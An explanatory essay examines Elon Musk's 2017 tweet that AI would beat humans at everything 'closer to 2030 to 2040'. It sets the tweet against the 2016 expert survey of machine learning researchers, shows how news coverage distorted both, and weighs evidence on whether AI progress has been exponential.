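# Elon Musk's 2017 forecast that AI would beat humans at everything "closer to 2030 to 2040"

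## What Musk wrote and how it was reported

In June 2017 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, forecast on Twitter that artificial intelligence (AI) would beat humans at everything "closer to 2030 to 2040". He was replying to a headline in New Scientist, a British science magazine, that attributed a date of 2060 to experts. The experts were 352 machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016. Musk thought 2060 was too late because he believed that AI progress is exponential and that the 2060 date assumed a steady pace.

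Musk's forecast is a good case for working out how to judge such claims because it has a date, a reason and a rival forecast to compare it with. The wording needs checking first, because several news outlets changed the meaning of the seventeen-word tweet when they reported it. The headline Musk was replying to had already changed the meaning of the survey.

### The tweet

Musk wrote "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo" (in my opinion), followed by "2060 would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential." Apart from a link, he wrote nothing else. A linear extrapolation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate. Exponential progress speeds up by a constant percentage each year, so its rate doubles at regular intervals.

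Accounts differ by a day on when Musk posted the tweet. Futurism's *Elon Musk Thinks AI Will Beat Humans at Everything by 2030* dates it to Monday 5 June, and Hunter-Hart, in *Elon Musk Predicts When A.I. Will Completely Surpass Humans* for the online magazine Inverse, also writes that he posted it on a Monday. Embedded copies of the tweet are stamped Tuesday 6 June 2017. Time zones probably explain the difference, since Monday evening in the United States is already Tuesday in Europe. Either date is acceptable in a citation.

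A second tweet with the same date stamp read "I hope I'm wrong". Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030* quotes it, and International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Your Job?* gives the natural interpretation, that Musk hoped he was wrong about the timeline. The remark fits his earlier warnings. *Elon Musk’s wildest predictions about the future* (Chirinos, 2022) recounts that in 2014 he called AI "our biggest existential threat" and tweeted that it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. So he was not hoping for an early date. But in April 2017 he had announced Neuralink, a company that aims to connect brains to computers so that people can keep pace with AI, and the case for such a product is stronger if AI is coming soon. Both facts are relevant to his possible motives, but they don't settle whether the forecast is any good.

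### The headline and the missing 50%

Timothy Revell's article in New Scientist was headlined "AI will be able to beat us at everything by 2060, say experts". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had reported a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks within 45 years. Counting 45 years from the 2016 survey gives 2061, which is close to the year in the headline, but the headline left out the 50% chance.

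A 50% date, also called a median date, is the year by which a forecaster, or a group's combined forecast, gives an event an even chance of having happened. One way to get it is to ask people by what year they think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the event will have happened, as Grace and colleagues did with some of their respondents. The answer for 50% is the 50% date. Someone whose 50% date is 2061 thinks the event is as likely to come after 2061, or never, as before it. "By 2060, say experts" leaves out the equal chance that machines will not have reached that point by 2060.

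A forecaster's 50% date also need not be the year they think most likely. AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts,

distinguishes the two in its January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It calls the most likely year the modal year, and the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened the median. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of its having arrived by then. His 10% date is 2027, his 50% date is 2030, and his 90% date is after 2050. A journalist could report any of these years as his prediction, and each would give readers a different idea of what he believes.

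Many journalists kept the probability in 2017. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, lists the coverage on her website (Grace, *Media*). CTV News had "50/50 chance machines could beat humans at 'every task' in 45 years". TechRepublic also kept the 50%, but wrote "every job" where the survey's 45-year figure was about tasks. Newsweek, like New Scientist, left out the probability and wrote that AI "Will Best Humans At Everything By 2060, Experts Say". The Daily Mail also left it out, and had AI outperforming humans in all tasks "in just 45 years". Yahoo at least hedged with "may". Nearly five years later, Chirinos, writing for Fortune, still gave the survey's result as "by 2060" with no probability.

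Musk appears to have been responding to the headline. His tweet disputes "2060", a year that is in the headline, while the paper's abstract gives "45 years" and the 50% chance. He may have read further, but nothing in the tweet shows it. The two forecasts are closer than "by 2060" and "2030 to 2040" suggest once the probabilities are included. The survey's combined forecast gave a 10% chance that AI would beat humans at everything within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance by 2061, so its chance for 2040 must lie between 10% and 50%. Taken together, the experts thought Musk's window was a real possibility but not the likelier outcome.

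### What Musk committed himself to

Musk claimed less than most reports suggest. "Everything" is New Scientist's word, and Musk did not define it. Grace and colleagues defined their threshold as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The headline omits cost, so it is unclear whether Musk would have counted a machine that beats the best surgeons at ten times the price. It is also unclear whether "everything" includes things that nobody does for a living.

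He gave no probability either, beyond the word "probably". On the ordinary reading, he thought the event more likely than not to come by about 2040, which puts his 50% date at about 2040 or earlier. He might instead have meant that his 50% date lay between 2030 and 2040, or that he would be surprised if the event fell outside those years. Even an arrival in 2049 would not strictly contradict him, since 2049 is closer to 2040 than to 2060. The ordinary reading seems the fairest, and it allows a comparison with the survey's 50% date, though Musk's own 50% date has to be inferred because he didn't give one.

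### How a ten-year range became 2030

Fox News strayed furthest from the tweet, giving an earlier date than Musk had. Its article opens with computers outmatching human brains "within just 13 years" and goes on to report Musk as having said that AI would beat us at just about everything "by 2030". His range ran from 13 to 23 years after 2017. Further down, the article does quote that range, with "imo" spelled out as "in my opinion", but it omits the tweet's second sentence, which gave his reason.

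Futurism put "by 2030" in its headline, the part most people saw, but the article itself is more accurate. It quotes New Scientist's headline, gives the survey result with its 50% probability, and explains that Musk disputed the timing because he found the prediction too linear. Nature World News (2017) also put "by 2030" in its headline but quoted the tweet word for word in the text.

The headline on Teslarati, a site that covers Musk's companies, has AI better than humans "in 2030", which reduces his range to a single year. Musk did not single out that year, and "by 2030" would at least have allowed for an earlier arrival. The article's first paragraph correctly gives "around 2030 to 2040".

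International Business Times erred in the other direction, with a headline saying Musk "Thinks We Have 30 Years Until AI Is Better Than Us At Everything". Thirty years from 2017 is 2047, later than his whole range. Perhaps someone misread "2030" as "30 years". The article's text gives his forecast as "2030 or 2040" instead of "2030 to 2040", and it also applies the forecast too broadly. It lists several of the survey's forecasts, including robot surgeons by 2053 and the automation of every human job within 120 years, then says Musk believes all of it will happen sooner. He was replying to a headline about one event, and the survey treated the automation of all jobs as a separate question with a much later answer.

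Every one of these outlets gave some version of both years in the body of its article or had the tweet in front of it, so ignorance of the tweet cannot explain the mistakes. A likelier explanation is the form of New Scientist's original headline, which had "by 2060". A rival headline in the same form needed "by" and another year, and 2030 is the more startling of Musk's two years. Even Hunter-Hart, who quotes both sentences of the tweet accurately, ends by reminding readers that 2030 is only 13 years away.

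Replacing "closer to 2030 to 2040" with "by 2030" is a mistake of logic as well as tone. A range restated with "by" should use its last year, and "by 2040" is a much weaker claim than "by 2030". If AI has not overtaken people at everything by the end of 2030, the forecast that Fox News and Futurism attributed to Musk will be wrong, but most of the period he gave will still remain.

Forecasters still run into this problem. Ord observes that academics may hope people will take a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. The AI Futures Project ran into it with *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In a January 2026 post, it objected that The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that its forecasters were confident of a 2027 arrival, when they had stressed their uncertainty from the start.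 The press had some basis for focusing on 2027, since the scenario's title names only that year, whereas Musk had given two years.

The survey team does not seem to have minded the coverage much. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, kept notes on it in *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, with entries for both New Scientist and Nature World News. The New Scientist entry does not mention the missing 50%, and the Nature World News entry records only that Musk believed in a faster timeline.

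### Reactions at the time

Hunter-Hart called the forecast "much more extreme" than the survey's and grouped Musk with "radical intellectuals like Ray Kurzweil", the American inventor and futurist. She based this on the tweet's second sentence, about exponential progress. The same reasoning underlies the singularity, a term that Kurzweil and others use for a point at which innovation becomes so dramatic that human life afterwards is unrecognisable. The comparison fits the form of Musk's argument, but it reads more into the tweet than it contains. Someone can expect machines to overtake us in the 2030s because progress compounds without holding any view about what happens next.

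*Yet another misguided prediction about AI*, a blog post from REINS, a Utrecht University research project on responsible intelligent systems, rejected both dates. According to the post, computers of the present kind will obviously never write good poems, do philosophy, give psychological advice, mourn, show compassion or understand mathematics. It argued that people who expect AI to surpass us at everything can point only to its continuing improvement at tasks, which comes mostly from faster computers and more data. Because the machines remain the same limited, deterministic kind, it concluded, progress must at some point reach the limits of the concepts behind them.

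This disagreement differs from the one between Musk and the survey because moving the date to 2060, or to 2160, would not resolve it. It depends heavily on what "everything" covers. One can judge a poem or a proof by looking at it, whoever or whatever produced it. But even if a machine did everything a mourner does, it might still be unclear whether it mourns, and mourning is hardly a task on which machines compete with human workers in the survey's sense. Someone could accept the blog's point about mourning and still think Musk right about every kind of paid work. The argument about limits is more serious, but the author gives no reason for thinking that those limits lie below human ability at any particular task.

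Eleni Vasilaki of the University of Sheffield gave a milder response to the survey in a comment carried by Nature World News. She accepted the growing evidence that machines can beat people at complex but specific tasks, though she saw little sign that AI as versatile as a human would appear soon. Unlike the Utrecht blogger, she made a claim about timing, so later evidence can count for or against it.

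Anyone quoting the tweet should therefore give both years, keep the "probably", and say that "everything" comes from the headline. If there is room for only one year, they should write "probably by 2040".

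## What the surveyed experts had forecast

New Scientist's experts were researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data rather than following hand-written rules. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), two of the field's leading conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

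A reply rate of 21% leaves room for bias, because people with strong views about the future of AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping the survey to 12 minutes and leaving its subject out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents. The non-respondents had started their PhDs about two and a half years earlier on average and had more citations. Neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected machines to overtake people, so these differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates, though unmeasured ones could have.

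Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so the headline date is based on forecasts from fewer than 352 people. In the published version of the paper, Grace and colleagues sorted the forecasts into four groups by respondents' citation counts, and the groups totaled 224 people.

### The two milestones

The team used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for the event in the headline, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the full definition, given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team told respondents to ignore any built-in advantage of being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". By this definition, HLMI could arrive while most people still had jobs, if employers had not yet bought the machines.

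A smaller group of respondents instead answered a question about full automation of labour, the point at which, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their answers were very different from the other group's, even though the two questions seem to describe the same event.

### How the answers became 2061

No respondent had to say "2061". The team calculated the date in four steps.

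1. Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. Half of them gave the number of years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half said how probable HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing).
2. The team fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma curve, to each respondent's three points. It shows that person's probability for every year, including years that the questions skipped.
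3. They averaged the curves year by year. The result is the aggregate forecast.
4. They looked for the year in which the aggregate forecast reached 50%. It did so after 45 years, in 2061.

A gamma curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. The probability that HLMI has arrived within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\,dx$$

where $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. For each respondent the team chose the $k$ and $\theta$ that brought the curve closest to the three points. Every gamma curve reaches 100% in the end, so the method has no place for someone who thinks HLMI may never come, as Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

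Averaging probabilities is less sensitive to extreme answers than averaging dates. Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again, including 27 who had originally named years for fixed probabilities. The median 50% date these 27 had given was 47 years away, but the mean was 453 years away, so a few of them must have given enormous numbers. One respondent who says "ten thousand years" can greatly raise an average of dates, but the same person only adds a probability close to 0% to an average of probabilities.

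The aggregate forecast differs from what the typical respondent believed because it is an average. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 80%, 20% and 5%. The average is 35%, although the researcher in the middle said 20%. The effect is strongest in the early years. The aggregate forecast reached 10% after nine years, but the median answer among respondents asked for a probability at ten years was 1%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers.

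The table gives the main results. The two median answers come from AI Impacts and the other figures from Grace and colleagues.

| Forecast | Answer | Counting from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance (aggregate forecast) | 9 years | 2025 |
| HLMI, 50% chance (aggregate forecast) | 45 years | 2061 |
| HLMI, 50% chance (median answer, fixed-probabilities framing) | 40 years | 2056 |
| HLMI within 40 years (median answer, fixed-years framing) | 30% chance | by 2056 |
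| Full automation of labour, 50% chance (aggregate forecast) | 122 years | 2138 |
| HLMI, 50% chance, respondents who studied in Asia | 30 years | 2046 |
| HLMI, 50% chance, respondents who studied in North America | 74 years | 2090 |

### Changing the question changed the date

The two rows for 2056 should agree, but respondents who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 40 years away, while those asked for the probability that it would arrive within 40 years said 30%. The years match exactly only because of a typo, as the team had meant to ask about 50 years. Respondents who named years gave earlier forecasts on nearly every question. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, adds that the same thing mostly happened when the team tried the questions on members of the public, so the effect is not unique to AI researchers. Nobody knew which framing produces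 better forecasts, and the team gave them equal weight.

Musk named years in his tweet, as did respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing, so the best comparison is their forecast of 2056. That is five years closer to his range than 2061.

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is much larger and harder to explain. The definitions imply that full automation should come no later than HLMI, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up every job. Yet in the aggregate forecasts, full automation came 77 years after HLMI. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. HLMI even came before the automation of one job, AI researcher, for which the median 50% date in the fixed-probabilities framing was 50 years away.

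Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of machine learning researchers should hold roughly the same views.

The gap reappeared in later surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its cause as unknown but suggests several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have taken automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite the instructions. Unlike the HLMI question, the full automation question also came after respondents had been asked to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail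 salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

This last difference looks like the most promising explanation. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents' median 50% date was 100 years away for the occupation they had picked as one of the last to be automated, and 90 years away for full automation. These numbers are so close that respondents probably still had the hard job in mind when they answered the final question. People who went straight to "every task" had no such example to think about. Thinking about particular jobs may have made people more careful, or it may have fixed their attention on the one job they found hardest to imagine a machine doing, so this explanation doesn't show that 2138 is the better forecast.

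In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander concludes that many respondents formed their opinions on the spot. He compares the gap with a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than supported the same right for "homosexuals". He argues that someone who has spent a career on computer vision or factory robots may never have considered when machines will do everything, so small changes in wording can have big effects.

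He seems broadly right, though 39% of the respondents said they had thought a lot or a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Another 33% said they had thought about it a little or very little. According to Grace, more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date, but the answers varied widely.

All of this weakens the case against Musk but does not strengthen the case for him. If New Scientist had used the forecast for full automation of labour in its headline, the year would have been 2138 and he would have looked a century too early. The experts' date shifts by 77 years depending on how the question is worded, so it is poor evidence against a forecast that differs from it by about 20 years.

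The forecasts varied with respondents' backgrounds almost as much as with the question's wording. The aggregate forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2046 among the 68 respondents who had taken their first degrees in Asia, and in 2090 among the 64 who had done so in North America. These groups were fairly small, but a 44-year gap is hard to attribute to chance, and Grace and colleagues found nearly the same gap between China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). It is also hard to explain by conditions in Asian laboratories, because many of the Asian-educated respondents had since moved elsewhere to study or work. The paper offers no explanation. The Asian-educated group's date was six years after the end of Musk's range, which made it closer to his forecast than to the headline he was disputing.

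### How likely the experts thought Musk's dates were

A gamma curve through the two published points of the experts' aggregate forecast, 10% at 9 years and 50% at 45, gives an estimated probability of about 16% by 2030 and just over 28% by 2040. The curve has a $k$ of about 1.23 and a $\theta$ of about 49 years.

These two figures are interpolated, not survey results. The actual aggregate forecast is an average of many gamma curves, so it may not be a gamma curve itself. A straight line between the same two points gives similar figures, 16% and 27%, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

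The experts gave HLMI about a one in eight chance of arriving between 2030 and 2040 and a 28% chance of arriving by 2040, so Musk's range lay well within their uncertainty. On the ordinary reading of his tweet, Musk put the chance by 2040 above 50%. The experts thought arrival by 2040 was less likely than he did, but their forecast gave it enough of a chance that they should not be astonished if it happens.

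The method of combining the respondents' answers matters more than the shape of the curve. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median $k$ and the median $\theta$ across respondents instead of averaging their curves, which gives outliers less influence. The 50% date moved only from 2061 to 2058, but the 10% date moved from 2025 to 2032. The probabilities for Musk's years fell to 7% by 2030 and 22% by 2040. Much of the early probability in the original forecast must have come from the minority who expected HLMI soon. The chance for 2040 is fairly similar under either method, but the chance for 2030, the year that Fox News and Futurism attributed to Musk, falls by more than half.

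### What other surveys had found

The 2061 date was later than those from earlier surveys. Grace wrote two or three days after Musk's tweet that the earlier surveys she knew of had put the date for a 50% chance of something like HLMI between 2035 and 2050. She found the later date surprising, given how much progress machine learning had made since then, but thought a stricter definition might partly explain it.

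Her team had adapted that definition from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom had polled four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly AI with human-level ability in all areas), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They received 170 replies. The median date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AI meeting the pollsters' definition was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most-cited authors.

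The survey's 2040 date matches the last year of Musk's range, but it was for an easier milestone. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A machine could do that while the best surgeons and lawyers still outperformed it and some professions remained beyond it. For machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, the median answer was a 10% chance within two years of the easier milestone and a 75% chance within 30. Someone who accepted the 2040 date could therefore still expect AI to beat humans at "everything", in New Scientist's sense, well after 2040.

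Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected instead that 72 of the 170 replies came from people at AGI conferences, who may be inclined to expect general intelligence soon because they have chosen to work on it. In January and February 2017 he put the same question to 200 authors from general AI conferences and 101 robotics researchers. Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 and 2065, respectively. He also asked 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics, and their median was 2039. Walsh posted the paper about two weeks after Musk's tweet, so Musk could not have read these results in it.

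Walsh's AI experts also gave 2061, the date in dispute, and Grace and colleagues cite his survey as a sign that their own result holds outside machine learning. They describe his question as almost identical to theirs, but he asked about matching a typical human in most professions, while they asked about beating humans at every task. Grace and colleagues themselves say that the easier definition should lead to earlier dates. Walsh's experts would presumably have given a later date for the harder one, unless respondents pay little attention to definitions, which would fit the trouble over full automation of labour. The match to the exact year means nothing in any case, because Walsh's respondents chose from a short list of dates that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and he worked out 2061 by interpolating between them.

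Musk's forecast is much closer to the non-experts' than to the experts'. The non-experts had found Walsh's questionnaire through an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players, which may have made rapid progress easier to imagine. Agreeing with the public does not make Musk wrong, and the experts' answers were not reliable enough to settle the question.

The clearest expert opposition to Musk's dates came from a cruder poll. In March 2016, Walsh recounts, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This is a higher bar than HLMI in some respects. Etzioni did not ask for probabilities. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.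 Only six chose 10 to 25 years (2026 to 2041), which includes all of Musk's range.

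## Was 2060 a linear extrapolation, and has progress been exponential?

Musk rejected 2060 on the grounds that it assumed a constant pace, whereas real progress is exponential. He could be wrong about how the experts reached their date and still be right about the pace, so the two claims need separate tests.

### What the experts assumed

The 2061 date comes from probabilities and years that the experts gave, not from an extrapolation. Each expert could have assumed any pace of progress, including an exponential one.

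Most respondents thought progress had sped up. Grace and colleagues asked them whether it had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the field, and 67% chose the second half while 10% chose the first. (A table in the same paper has 65% and 11%.) The median career was six years, so the typical respondent was comparing about 2010 to 2013 with 2013 to 2016. Their answers are evidence of acceleration but not of exponential progress, because a single jump in 2013 would have produced the same result.

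It is unclear why people who had seen progress accelerate still gave such a late date. They may have expected the acceleration to end, or thought that most of the work remained. Many were sceptical of runaway growth. The team presented respondents with an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Half rated the argument unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% rated it likely.

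### A real linear extrapolation

The survey also collected the data for the linear extrapolation Musk had in mind. Using a method suggested by the economist Robin Hanson, the team asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to roughly human-level ability it had covered in that time. If a researcher has worked for six years and seen 15% of the distance covered, the full distance would take 40 years at that rate, with 34 remaining.

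AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies this calculation to 107 answers and gets a median date of 2056. Respondents who were asked directly for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI also gave a median of 2056. So Musk was wrong about how the experts reached their date, but a linear extrapolation from their own data gives nearly the same date.

The match is less impressive when the answers are split by experience. The median was 2044 for the 69 people with less than ten years in their area, 2106 for the 38 with at least ten, and 2162 for the eight with at least twenty. Hanson's informal survey of about 15 experts, all with at least twenty years' experience, gives 2392.

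Acceleration could explain much of this spread, since researchers with long careers worked through slow decades that newcomers never saw. In that case, the newcomers' 2044 is the better extrapolation of the pace in 2016, and it falls only four years after Musk's range. But AI Impacts also suggests that less experienced researchers may overrate the progress they have seen. The method is also biased towards early dates because it estimates when the median research area will reach human level, while HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach it.

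### What an exponential does to the date

Suppose AI covered 20% of the distance to human level in the ten years before 2017. At a constant rate, the remaining 80% would take another 40 years, which gives 2057, close to the 2060 estimate. If the rate doubled every decade, AI would cover 40% in the next ten years and could cover 80% in the ten after that, so it would reach human level in about 16 years, in 2033, which is within Musk's range.

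It works less well if AI had covered only 5% of the distance. The same doubling then takes about 34 years and gives 2051, well outside his range. In general, if AI covered a share $f$ of the distance in the last $T$ years and the rate doubles every $T$ years, the time remaining is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{1+f}{2f}$$

compared with $T(1-f)/f$ at a constant rate. The table gives the resulting dates, with a faster doubling for comparison.

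| Distance covered, 2007 to 2017 | Constant rate | Rate doubles every 10 years | Rate doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2057 | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10% | 2107 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 5% | 2207 | 2051 | 2037 |

If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, Musk's dates require AI to have covered about 11% to 25% of the distance in the previous decade. He gave neither a share nor a doubling time, so his reason supports an earlier date than a constant rate would give, but not 2030 or 2040 in particular.

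### Exponential inputs

The tweet does not specify which quantity grows exponentially. The claim is easiest to defend for the resources that go into AI. Respondents to the 2016 survey were told that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in a decade. Software has improved much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means that training a model of the same ability takes roughly a sixth as much computation each year as it did the year before.

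Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in AI capabilities has come mainly from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Extrapolating from hardware alone would therefore have missed most of that growth. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated.

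Exponential growth in resources need not produce exponential growth in ability, however. Suppose ability $A$ rises by a fixed amount $k$ each time computing power $C$ doubles, and computing power doubles every $d$ years. Then

$$A(t) = A(0) + k\log_2\frac{C(t)}{C(0)} = A(0) + \frac{k}{d}\,t$$

which is a straight line. The exponential input has produced exactly the linear progress that Musk rejected.

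The 2016 respondents may have believed something like this. The team asked them to imagine that hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20 over the decade, which is about half as many halvings of the price. The median answer, reported by AI Impacts, was 50% less AI progress. Taken literally, that answer means each halving of the price led to about the same amount of progress. But 50% is also an easy number to write down when a question is about halving something.

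### Has ability grown exponentially?

The best case for Musk comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI agent would succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this "time horizon" measures difficulty, since the agent usually works much faster than a person. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line.

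In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole series, and every 131 days since 2023. At the faster pace, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings, or two and a half years.

METR found similar exponential trends outside software, although the horizons differed greatly between fields. Those differences matter less for Musk's forecast than their size suggests, because a field where AI's horizon is a thousand times shorter is only ten doublings behind, which is under four years at 131 days per doubling. If the trend held for every kind of work, his forecast would look too slow.

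METR's results may not extend beyond its tests, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, because agents did worse on messier tasks. By May 2026 the best models were also too capable for the tests, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models were weaker at judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

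The doubling time seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is harder to say how much progress a doubling represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

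Progress over the same period is linear on a different measure, the capabilities index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines scores from many tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on it. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

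The two results are compatible. Earthquakes of magnitude 5, 6 and 7 are also evenly spaced on the magnitude scale, though each releases about 32 times the energy of the one before. Whether AI's ability has grown exponentially depends on which scale we use to measure it, and nobody has a good argument for either scale. The index also has an arbitrary zero, so it makes no sense to ask whether ability has "doubled" on it.

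If progress were exponential, the index's rate of increase would double at regular intervals. Epoch AI dates a 90% increase in the rate to April 2024, and there may have been another since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its finding as progress about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase.

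Two near-doublings about 18 months apart are what we would expect if Musk's claim were right, but two is a small sample, and the second is an estimate for a single company. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to older results and tested how well each predicted newer ones. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures. On those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times steeper, but several curves that keep bending upwards also did well. On the fourth measure, where models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a single straight line did best. The three measures that showed acceleration focus on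 mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

Musk was right that the pace would not stay constant. His word "exponential" fits the growth in inputs to AI and in the length of software tasks it can complete, but the evidence is not yet enough to tell whether AI's general ability has grown exponentially or in a couple of large jumps.

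### How the experts' shorter forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones. The experts expected many of them within a decade, so some of their forecasts can already be checked. Levermore (2023) compared their median forecasts with progress as of February 2023. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the milestones, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9 by then.

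He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given to each event and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner, and 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures) if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times later.

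This counts somewhat against Musk, whose forecast in effect divided the experts' 45-year wait by 2 to 3.5. But the experts' score of 0.21 is modest, since someone who expected 9 successes and gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance would have scored about 0.22. The experts were right about how many milestones AI would reach but not much better than that forecaster overall, though Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which probably made them look worse than they were.

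Luck may have helped with the total. Alexander points out that when Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, the new panel did far worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the panel expected, and some of those had already happened when it answered. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that the panel had put four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that researchers in both years gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable for a hard problem, and that the 2016 numbers happened to be about right.

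Even people who are good at short-term forecasts might not be good at forecasting HLMI. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025 and found that the median was close on most of the technical tests. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. People who make similar predictions about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive.

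### The milestones at the end of 2026

Since Levermore's grading, the experts' largest errors have been in mathematics, where they were far too cautious. Their median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for university students, by 2051. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, about 26 years ahead of that forecast. The best human entrant scored 90.

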